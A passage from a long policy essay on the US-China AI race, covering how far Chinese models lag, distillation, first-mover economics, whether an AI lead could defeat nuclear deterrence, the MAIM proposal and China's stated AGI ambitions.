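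IFP's estimate that distillation accounts for half of the expected lead is less certain. Subtracting 6.5 months from the expected 13 gives roughly the lead that researchers observe, which leaves no room for the other ways Chinese companies catch up. American laboratories pay very high prices for new training environments (the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning), and followers buy them later at a steep discount, according to the newsletter Interconnects. Brookings argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American researchers recognise. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. If these other factors matter, either distillation closes the gap by less than 6.5 months or the lead without any catching up would be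 longer than 13 months.

The ChinaTalk essay uses the broader term "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another, because it covers discounted data, stolen secrets and proven methods as well as distillation. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) similarly separates what Chinese companies can do with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips. The distinction matters most for predicting how the gap would change if American companies slowed down.

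A company that catches up by copying the leader may find it hard to overtake. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites Chinese media reports that he thought distillation could at best narrow the gap with ByteDance's American rivals, not close it and move ahead. A follower that learns from the leader should slow down as it runs out of things to copy, which is a reason not to extend catch-up trends too far. By Mozilla's calculation, the length of task that open models can handle is doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Open models would take the lead in less than a year if those rates held.

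Late 2026 may provide a partial test of IFP's estimate. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. An American rule restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres came into force on 19 November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.ai has already delayed its next flagship model. It also reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Tom's Hardware writes that the gap could widen to about nine months. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the gap should eventually approach 13 months. But the two measures arrived so close together that a wider gap would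 not show how much each had contributed.

### Leads in earlier technology races

Bostrom's 2014 book includes a table of when countries first acquired strategically important technologies. The lags between the two superpowers varied widely. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the United States. The United States launched its first satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union did so in October 1957, and the first American flew in space just over three weeks after Yuri Gagarin in 1961. But the Soviet Union took about five years to match American missiles that carried several independently targeted warheads.

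As with AI, the length of a lead can depend on what counts as catching up. The United States tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some fusion, but it did not test a design comparable to the American one until November 1955, three years after the American test.

A lead of three to nine months in AI is therefore at the short end of the historical range. None of the earlier leads let one superpower permanently dominate the other. They do not settle whether a lead in AI could, because an AI system might help design its successors in a way that the first satellite could not.

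Knowing what is possible has often helped the second country. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI companies give away this knowledge whenever they release a model. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The company said little about its methods, but rivals now knew that the approach worked and could concentrate on it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins, within seven months of its release.

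Google published the design of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. From cases like this, Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may also speed up its competitors. But Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers are large enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

Some technologies spread much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the finest circuits on chips, as fields in which leaders have stayed ahead for decades. These fields depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. AI relies on such skills as well as on knowledge that is easy to share. Anyone can read a paper about a training method, but only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking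 machines. The United States and its allies could therefore lead by months in models and by many years in chipmaking equipment. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The American advantage in the computing power that developers can use is much smaller, at 16-fold, mostly because Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent American chips.

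### What first movers gain in business

Companies care about customers as well as test scores, and economists have long studied whether the first company in a market keeps its lead. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery identified three main ways it could. It can stay ahead technologically through experience, patents or secrets. It can secure scarce assets, such as the best locations or suppliers, before its rivals do. Or its customers may stay because switching would take money or effort.

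They also described advantages of entering a market later. Followers can copy the pioneer's research at lower cost and wait to see which products people want. A change in technology or taste can make the pioneer's investments obsolete, and a company with a profitable old product may be slow to replace it.

Later research found that pioneers did worse than earlier studies had suggested. Those studies had often relied on surveys of surviving companies, which leave out pioneers that failed and may include successful latecomers that describe themselves as first. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records instead for *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), and found that almost half of market pioneers failed. The companies that led their markets early in the growth phase did much better, although they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. In *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage*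 (2005), Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued that a pioneer's chance of a lasting advantage depends most on the pace of change. The chance is best when both the technology and the market develop gradually, and worst when both change fast.

AI is changing fast on both counts, so this research suggests that the lead should change hands often. The lead in capability has done so. Google invented the transformer, OpenAI took the lead with it, and Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model in November 2026. OpenAI has kept more of its lead with consumers, which it gained by being first with a popular product. 80,000 Hours puts the monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot at about 380 million, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

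### Prices, customers and switching

Prices suggest that AI companies can't charge high prices for a given level of ability for long. The cost of using a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from roughly $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) in the three years before Mozilla's 2026 report, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. This 50-fold drop means that the price halved about every six and a half months. Mozilla attributes much of the drop to open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's, which forced other developers to cut prices.

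Many customers have also switched, at least where switching is easy. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, Chinese models' share of the tokens used by businesses rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. But OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models and switch between them. Among large companies in the wider economy, Mozilla found that 73% had adopted closed models and 57% open ones, so many must use both.

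Open models bring in a much smaller share of revenue than of tokens because they are far cheaper. Closed developers took 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, though open models have gained share since. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. A few months' lag may thus cost a company most of the available revenue, though part of the difference must be because the Chinese companies tend to give away their best models.

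Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An investor quoted in the same article expects open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' requests. The other 5% could still be very valuable if it included the work that only the best models can do. Interconnects argues that the market already works roughly this way: the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open models take over older tasks at lower prices. A leader in such a market has to keep releasing better models to stay ahead.

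### Could the leaders still entrench themselves?

Arbel and Tokson doubt that any company will gain lasting dominance, because AI products have few network effects. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, which makes it hard for a rival network to get started. But a company that uses Claude to write software gains little directly when other companies do the same, and it can switch if another model gives similar results. Arbel and Tokson concede that there are strong arguments on both sides and that companies might still find durable advantages in cost, speed or reliability.

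The best evidence for entrenchment concerns scarce assets, which are part of Lieberman and Montgomery's account. A follower that learns how a model works from leaked research papers may still be unable to buy the chips to train its successor. Heffernan cites private AI investment in 2025 of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although Chinese government funds complicate the comparison. Goldman Sachs expected the largest American cloud companies to spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, and China's major technology companies to spend about $102 billion.

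Compute also determines how much a country can use its models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote workers. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times the compute, that country can employ roughly ten times as many of these workers, including on AI research. China could narrow such a gap by building or renting more compute.

User data might also help the leaders. Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, predicts in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A company with hundreds of millions of users, or many professionals using its coding agent, has more of this feedback than a company that publishes its weights and never sees what people do with them. Lambert also stresses that only real revenue brings in more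 investment, which is the economic feedback loop that Sytsma modelled.

Together, these forces could protect a small group of rich developers from everyone else, but not from one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have large budgets, many users and access to advanced chips. This protection would be an important advantage for the United States, but it would not support a company's belief that it must be first or lose everything.

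### When a month contains more progress

A lag of a few months has so far meant a modest difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that closed models can complete tasks that take a skilled person 8 to 12 hours, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months. A follower 4.4 months behind can therefore handle tasks of roughly 5 to 7 hours. If task length doubled every month, the same lag would let the leader complete tasks 21 times as long as the follower's.

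A lead can shrink in months while the difference in what the models can do stays the same or grows. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Kimi K3* (July 2026). He estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and probably six. That was fewer months than before, but he added that "the months are denser now".

The measurements so far can't show whether followers would keep up if progress became much faster, because they come from a period when no developer had automated most of its research and followers could study and distil near-frontier models soon after the leaders built them. A leader that expected its next model to greatly speed up its own research would have a reason to keep that model private. Its rivals would then lose a source of training data, and anyone comparing public models might underestimate its lead for months.

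## Would a lead in AI be enough to overpower a nuclear-armed rival?

A state with a large lead in AI still couldn't dictate to a rival that could destroy its cities. The rival keeps that ability as long as it has second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate. To dominate the rival, the leading state would have to defeat this capability, be confident of success beforehand, and act before the rival could respond.

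### What a decisive military advantage requires

Katzke and Futerman say a decisive military advantage would require both a sudden leap in capability and the defeat of nuclear deterrence. The weaker side can deter a war without being able to win it. In their example, the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not accept losing a major city to do so. They add that the leading state would have to be able to beat any plausible coalition of other states and their AI systems, not just its main rival.

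In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or it could shoot down the missiles after launch.

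Coming close may not be enough. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60% chance of sinking all ten, and a single survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for how much victory would have to be worth to justify the gamble:

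V = [I + (1 − π)D] ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the upfront cost. If I is negligible, an attacker with a 60% chance of success should strike only if victory is worth at least two-thirds of D. With a 99% chance, victory needs to be worth only about a hundredth of D.

Strategists disagree about the value of a strike that destroys most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. The American government has long taken a different view, known as damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If the government is right, AI could make the leading country's threats more credible without giving it a decisive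 advantage.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are full of noise, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines these sensors detected.

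Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that large satellite constellations could help an attacker find a rival's submarines. Radar satellites can detect some submarine wakes in any weather, and the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. Satellites with lasers could detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Pimpale concedes that satellites would reveal a submarine's position only temporarily, so the attacker would still need huge numbers of drones to track it.

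Winter-Levy doubts that drones could track submarines across whole oceans, because most have little endurance and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. The United States became good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to cross narrow waters, but it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

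Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which move between tunnels, bridges and other hiding places. AI may be more useful for finding these, since the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Better analysis could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search and bomb. But Lalwani points out that a defender can hang nets over roads, use decoy trucks and move launchers under cloud. Many of these measures are cheap, so a country doesn't need AI as good as the leader's to protect its launchers.

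### Missile defence and command networks

A defence against a large attack would have to track hundreds of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within 30 minutes. AI might help predict their paths and tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data about the decoys, which rivals have strong reason to hide or falsify. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

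An attack on command networks would try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the people who fire the weapons. Bombing is a poor way to do this because some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Cyberattacks are more plausible, and Winter-Levy considers them the most uncertain part of the question. An attack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to hunt for submarines and launchers. But the attacker couldn't rehearse on the real network, since a rival that detected the test might think a nuclear strike had begun. The attacker could rehearse on a copy, but the copy's accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about a highly secret system.

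Cutting the network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country, and it may contain an order to fire.

### Cheap weapons in large numbers

Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has kept missile defense from undermining nuclear deterrence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, mostly by automating the work of engineers and administrators. The country leading in AI might then be able to afford tens of thousands of interceptors in space, along with the satellites and drones needed to find its rival's weapons.

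Pimpale's own figures make this look harder than he suggests. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only make it as expensive as the missile. He also cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending. Eliminating those costs would reduce the cost of the product to between a third and a half of what it was. For a tenfold reduction, the remaining costs, which include materials, parts and factory work, would also have to fall by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale does give some reason to think that they could fall a long way, since a device that helps a satellite to orient itself can cost over $100,000 although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

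He also argues that more accurate missiles would let an attacker use much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That would weaken the moral restraint on a first strike. Greater accuracy would not help the attacker destroy a submarine it had failed to find.

### Whether a rival would have time to adapt

Most of these obstacles depend on the defender having time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that it may not. The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, an attacker might find a weakness long before the defender could replace the fleet. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is bleaker, concluding that nuclear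 weapons only give a lagging state time to improve its deterrent, and that the state could not improve it fast enough without comparable AI.

Winter-Levy agrees that the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leading country new capabilities faster than its rivals can adapt. A leap in the analysis of existing intelligence would be especially dangerous because a rival might not notice it, whereas tens of thousands of satellites would be easy to see. But the attacker also has to adapt, by testing the new system, changing its military plans and persuading a president to trust a machine with the country's survival. He expects these steps to take much longer than the technical breakthrough, though nobody knows how long.

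A leader in AI might try to avoid the nuclear problem by using another kind of power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as an open question whether propaganda and highly persuasive AI could bring about a decisive advantage without an attack. The record of economic pressure isn't encouraging. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but still can't make it give up what it considers vital. For comparison, RAND's model of economic competition treated a hundredfold income gap as extreme.

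### What the United States did with its nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Its bombs helped force Japan to surrender, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. Japan was already losing and had almost no way to hit back at American cities.

The monopoly achieved much less against the Soviet Union. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating at talks in London in September 1945, but they conceded little. In 1946, the Soviet Union opposed the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Soviet troops did leave northern Iran that year under American and United Nations pressure. President Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

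Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June Soviet forces cut the land routes to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although the ones it sent couldn't carry atomic bombs. An airlift kept the city supplied until Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have discouraged him from shooting down the transport planes or invading Western Europe, but nobody knows how much he wanted to do either.

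One reason for these limits was that the United States had very few atomic bombs: about nine in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and around 50 in 1948. Another was that the bombs might not have won a war. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have advanced into Western Europe.

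American leaders also didn't want to start another war. Winter-Levy says they doubted the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack and didn't want the world to see them as the aggressor. A few prominent people argued for a preventive strike or an ultimatum while the nuclear monopoly lasted, but the government never adopted either proposal.

The comparison with AI holds in an important way, since inventing a weapon first did not give the United States enough weapons, a workable plan, or the will to carry it out. But a leader in AI would face a harder task, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in those four years and today's rivals have hundreds or thousands. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how the early American advantage gave way to second-strike forces on both sides and eventually to arms control treaties.

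But advanced AI, unlike an atomic bomb, could help to build its successors. A government with much better AI could also use it in small steps, to spy on a rival, steal its plans and sabotage its equipment, without ever making a decision as momentous as a president's choice in 1948 of whether to drop the bomb.

### Two recent leads in cyber capability

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

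The lead was short. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards. By October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. According to CyberScoop in November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. The centre considered the attacks faster and cheaper than before, but not a new kind of attack.

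Some of the power from such a lead could outlast it, because repairing software is slow. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. A government that had kept such a list secret could have used it for spying or sabotage. Disarming a nuclear power would be much harder. Pimpale, who takes the threat to deterrence seriously, doubts that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but suggests that AI like Mythos could help confuse them or delay a response.

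The second case became public on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first and have not disclosed the algorithms or their methods. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the discovery did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

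A government that could secretly read a rival's messages would have a valuable advantage in a crisis or a negotiation. Outsiders cannot judge how much of this advantage the discovery offers without knowing which algorithms are weak. However, neither company had the discovery to itself, and a foreign developer with a similar model might find the same flaws. The announcement also gave everyone a reason to change their encryption, which would protect future messages but not those a spy had already recorded. An attacker who could read all of the messages would still have to find the rival's submarines.

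Both leads were valuable to a company or an intelligence agency, but neither gave the United States the ability to overpower China or Russia.

### How the belief could start a war

Leaders who expect a rival to dominate them may act before they know whether AI can defeat their nuclear forces. The formula for a first strike assumes that waiting is safe. Suppose instead that a government expects to be subjugated if a rival's AI project continues, and considers that half as bad as nuclear war. Attacking the project would make sense if the attack had a better than 50% chance of stopping it without a nuclear war. If the government thought losing the race would be a tenth as bad as nuclear war, the chance of success would have to be above 90%.

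Katzke and Futerman think a rival might convince itself that such an attack would lead only to a limited war. It could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, assuming the United States would not respond with an all-out nuclear strike. They cite a war game about the race to AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because players in a game don't risk their own cities.

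*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which the first state to obtain AGI dominates completely, the loser has no credible second strike, and waiting does nothing to reduce the shared risk of catastrophe. States in this model race even when they know that the technology is unsafe, and the paper calls the conditions that produce this behavior the "suicide region". An article for the Lowy Institute concludes from similar reasoning that a state would launch an unfinished AGI to stop its rival from going first. But the paper's model assumes that AGI neutralizes a rival's nuclear weapons, which is the point in doubt, so it is more convincing as an account of what leaders might do if they believed this.

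RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The world would therefore not necessarily be safer once one state had won the race, because that state might start a war to protect its lead.

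What leaders believe about AGI greatly affects that risk. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) uses the RAND work to point out a dilemma. Explaining the full power of AI to policymakers might make them more likely to attack, but keeping them ignorant is hard to defend. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which has itself done much to explain AI's power to policymakers. Lalwani suggests, more practically, that governments should be careful about calling AI a wonder weapon that they must build first.

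Uncertainty might also make leaders more cautious. A separate RAND paper, summarised in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, finds that uncertainty can increase the pressure to attack, but can also discourage leaders from taking a great risk to counter a danger whose size and timing they don't know. Horowitz (2026) similarly argues that the risks of errors and accidents could make governments more careful about where they use AI in nuclear forces.

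A state that doubts its nuclear deterrent has options short of attack. Pimpale expects such states to build more weapons and rely more on launching as soon as they detect an incoming strike. Winter-Levy adds that they might authorize lower-ranking officers to fire. Each step makes a disarming strike harder but an accidental war more likely, and a state could take all of them in response to a capability its rival never acquires.

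### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of preventive attack to create stability. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, any state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this would deter every state from trying. Rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

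*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the proposal's comparison of a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A state that expects to be so outmatched if a rival gets superintelligence first may see sabotage as the moderate choice.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in when a state has to carry out its threat. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, which is usually hard to miss. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the rival's project succeeds, so it must decide that the project is close to a decisive advantage. That judgment could easily be wrong, as the difficulty of dating and comparing AI models suggests. Waiting for better evidence doesn't solve the problem, because sabotage, Pimpale warns, works only if it comes early. Once the lead is large enough, the leader has already trained the AI that matters.

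China may have less trouble than other states detecting a rival's AI progress. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American projects closely and doubts that American companies could keep their technical progress secret from it. It also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to sabotage a project to build it. MAIM therefore works only among states that share the belief in decisive advantage, and it gives each a motive to watch the others for signs of a breakthrough.

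Michael Mazarr of RAND objects to basing order on threats of preventive war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Defenders of MAIM can reply that the threat exists anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM describes the situation states are already in, because they can sabotage one another's AI projects fairly easily. On that view, governments should make the situation safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

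This argument gives good reason to doubt that governments could simply ignore the danger, but it is less persuasive as a reason to expect stability. States can sabotage a project without agreeing on what would justify it, and a government that expects sabotage may hide its work or spread it across many sites. That would make the threat harder to carry out without removing the fear behind it.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) uses a game model to show that sabotage can be rational for both sides when they play only once. Cooperation can become possible when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. As in the models of racing, the outcome depends heavily on whether states believe that the technology threatens them as well as their rivals.

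Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), aims to make it less important who wins the AI race. It advises the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's advanced AI, however the technology develops, rather than try to win the race or restrict progress. For conventional forces, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends using AI to field large numbers of weapons, deceive the enemy, decentralise command and resist cyberattack.

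Resilience has an advantage over sabotage because it doesn't require a government to guess how close its rival is to superintelligence. The government can add decoys and repair its command networks now, and if its deterrent looks secure, it has less reason to panic when a rival announces a breakthrough. Replacing large systems such as submarines is slow, so a government that waits for proof that AI can find them may start too late.

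## Is China racing for the same prize?

The case for racing is strongest if China is set on reaching superintelligence first, but the public evidence suggests that its government is not. The government wants world-class AI and independence from American technology, but its plans put more weight on spreading AI through the economy. Several heads of Chinese AI companies do want to build AGI or superintelligence, so the answer depends on whether "China" means the leadership, the ministries or the companies.

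### The leadership

Xi Jinping has for years described AI as a contest. In 2018 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, that AI could help China win the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* presents these speeches as steps toward making AGI a national goal, but acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in 2018. He could have said the same things if he expected only an ordinary lead in an important industry.

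Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the event, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies highlights his warning about "loss of control", his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She is not sure that he meant the same thing by it as AI safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group adds that Chinese officials treated such dangers as distant while Chinese models lagged, but have begun to address them more actively now that the models are approaching the frontier.

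Xi also repeated China's commitment to open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees this as a chance for China to make other countries depend on its technology. A leader who expected the first country with superintelligence to rule the rest would have good reason to keep the country's best models at home. Giving them away makes more sense for a country that is behind, or that mainly wants customers and influence. But Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some Chinese open models, though it might only want to protect know-how.

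### Plans, ministries and chips

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, sent its "AI Plus" policy to every ministry and provincial government, with the aim of integrating AI broadly and deeply into Chinese life (State Council, 2025). According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the policy aims for over 70% adoption of new AI applications, such as agents, by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It also aims for China to become an "intelligent economy and society" by 2035.

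Specialists disagree about what this policy shows. In Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, the Chinese professor Gong Ke says that the policy doesn't mention AGI or chips because the government, though it understands the importance of both, puts more emphasis on adoption. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the same document made AGI part of long-term national planning. But the passages it quotes are about agents, scientific models and companies built around AI, so they support Gong on the wording. Jamestown's argument that frontier research and wide use reinforce each other is stronger. A country that wants agents in every industry needs strong general models, and the income from those agents can help pay for better models.

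The evidence from other plans depends partly on translation. The 2017 plan for world leadership in AI called for research on *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI or simply general-purpose AI. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 uses the same phrase in a promise that Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That can be true only if the phrase meant something weaker in 2017. In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant found the promise alarming, while another preferred the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

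Either way, the promise takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. Trivium thinks the word "explore" may reflect Beijing's doubt that scaling up today's methods is the only route to more general AI. The same plan has a full section on technological self-reliance and promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve it.

China's national and local governments also fund AGI research. The ministries of science and education backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of people. In 2023, Beijing's city government published measures for exploring "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province offered winners of an AGI competition subsidies that could run into the millions. Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025.

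These programmes are evidence that parts of the Chinese state want AGI, but they are weaker evidence of a national race, because local governments often crowd into whatever technology Beijing favours. MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* describes cash-strapped local governments jumping on the AI Plus bandwagon. In the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu warns against "blindly rushing" into AI and says that provinces and cities need not duplicate one another's efforts. Some of the money also goes to practical projects. According to Harvard's D^3 Institute, the city of Liuzhou put 200 million yuan into the robot maker UBTECH to get its machines into local car supply chains.

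Chip policy is more revealing because Beijing had to choose between faster AI progress now and more independence later. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that after the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited their import to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected the next two years to settle the world's future would presumably let its developers buy every good chip they could get. Beijing may have reasoned that Washington could cut off the supply again at any time, but a government that reasons this way is also preparing for a long contest.

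The ministries' record broadly fits the description of Beijing's approach after DeepSeek released its R1 model in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Beijing put more emphasis on AI as a source of economic growth, encouraged its adoption at home and kept pursuing self-sufficiency. It also began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks, but its actions lagged behind its statements. When the paper was written, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes represented the country abroad but did not appear set up to test frontier models.

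### The companies

The clearest statements of ambition come from company leaders. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Brookings says DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also talks about AGI as a turning point, but it treats the two men as exceptions in an industry that mostly competes on efficiency, adoption and robotics.

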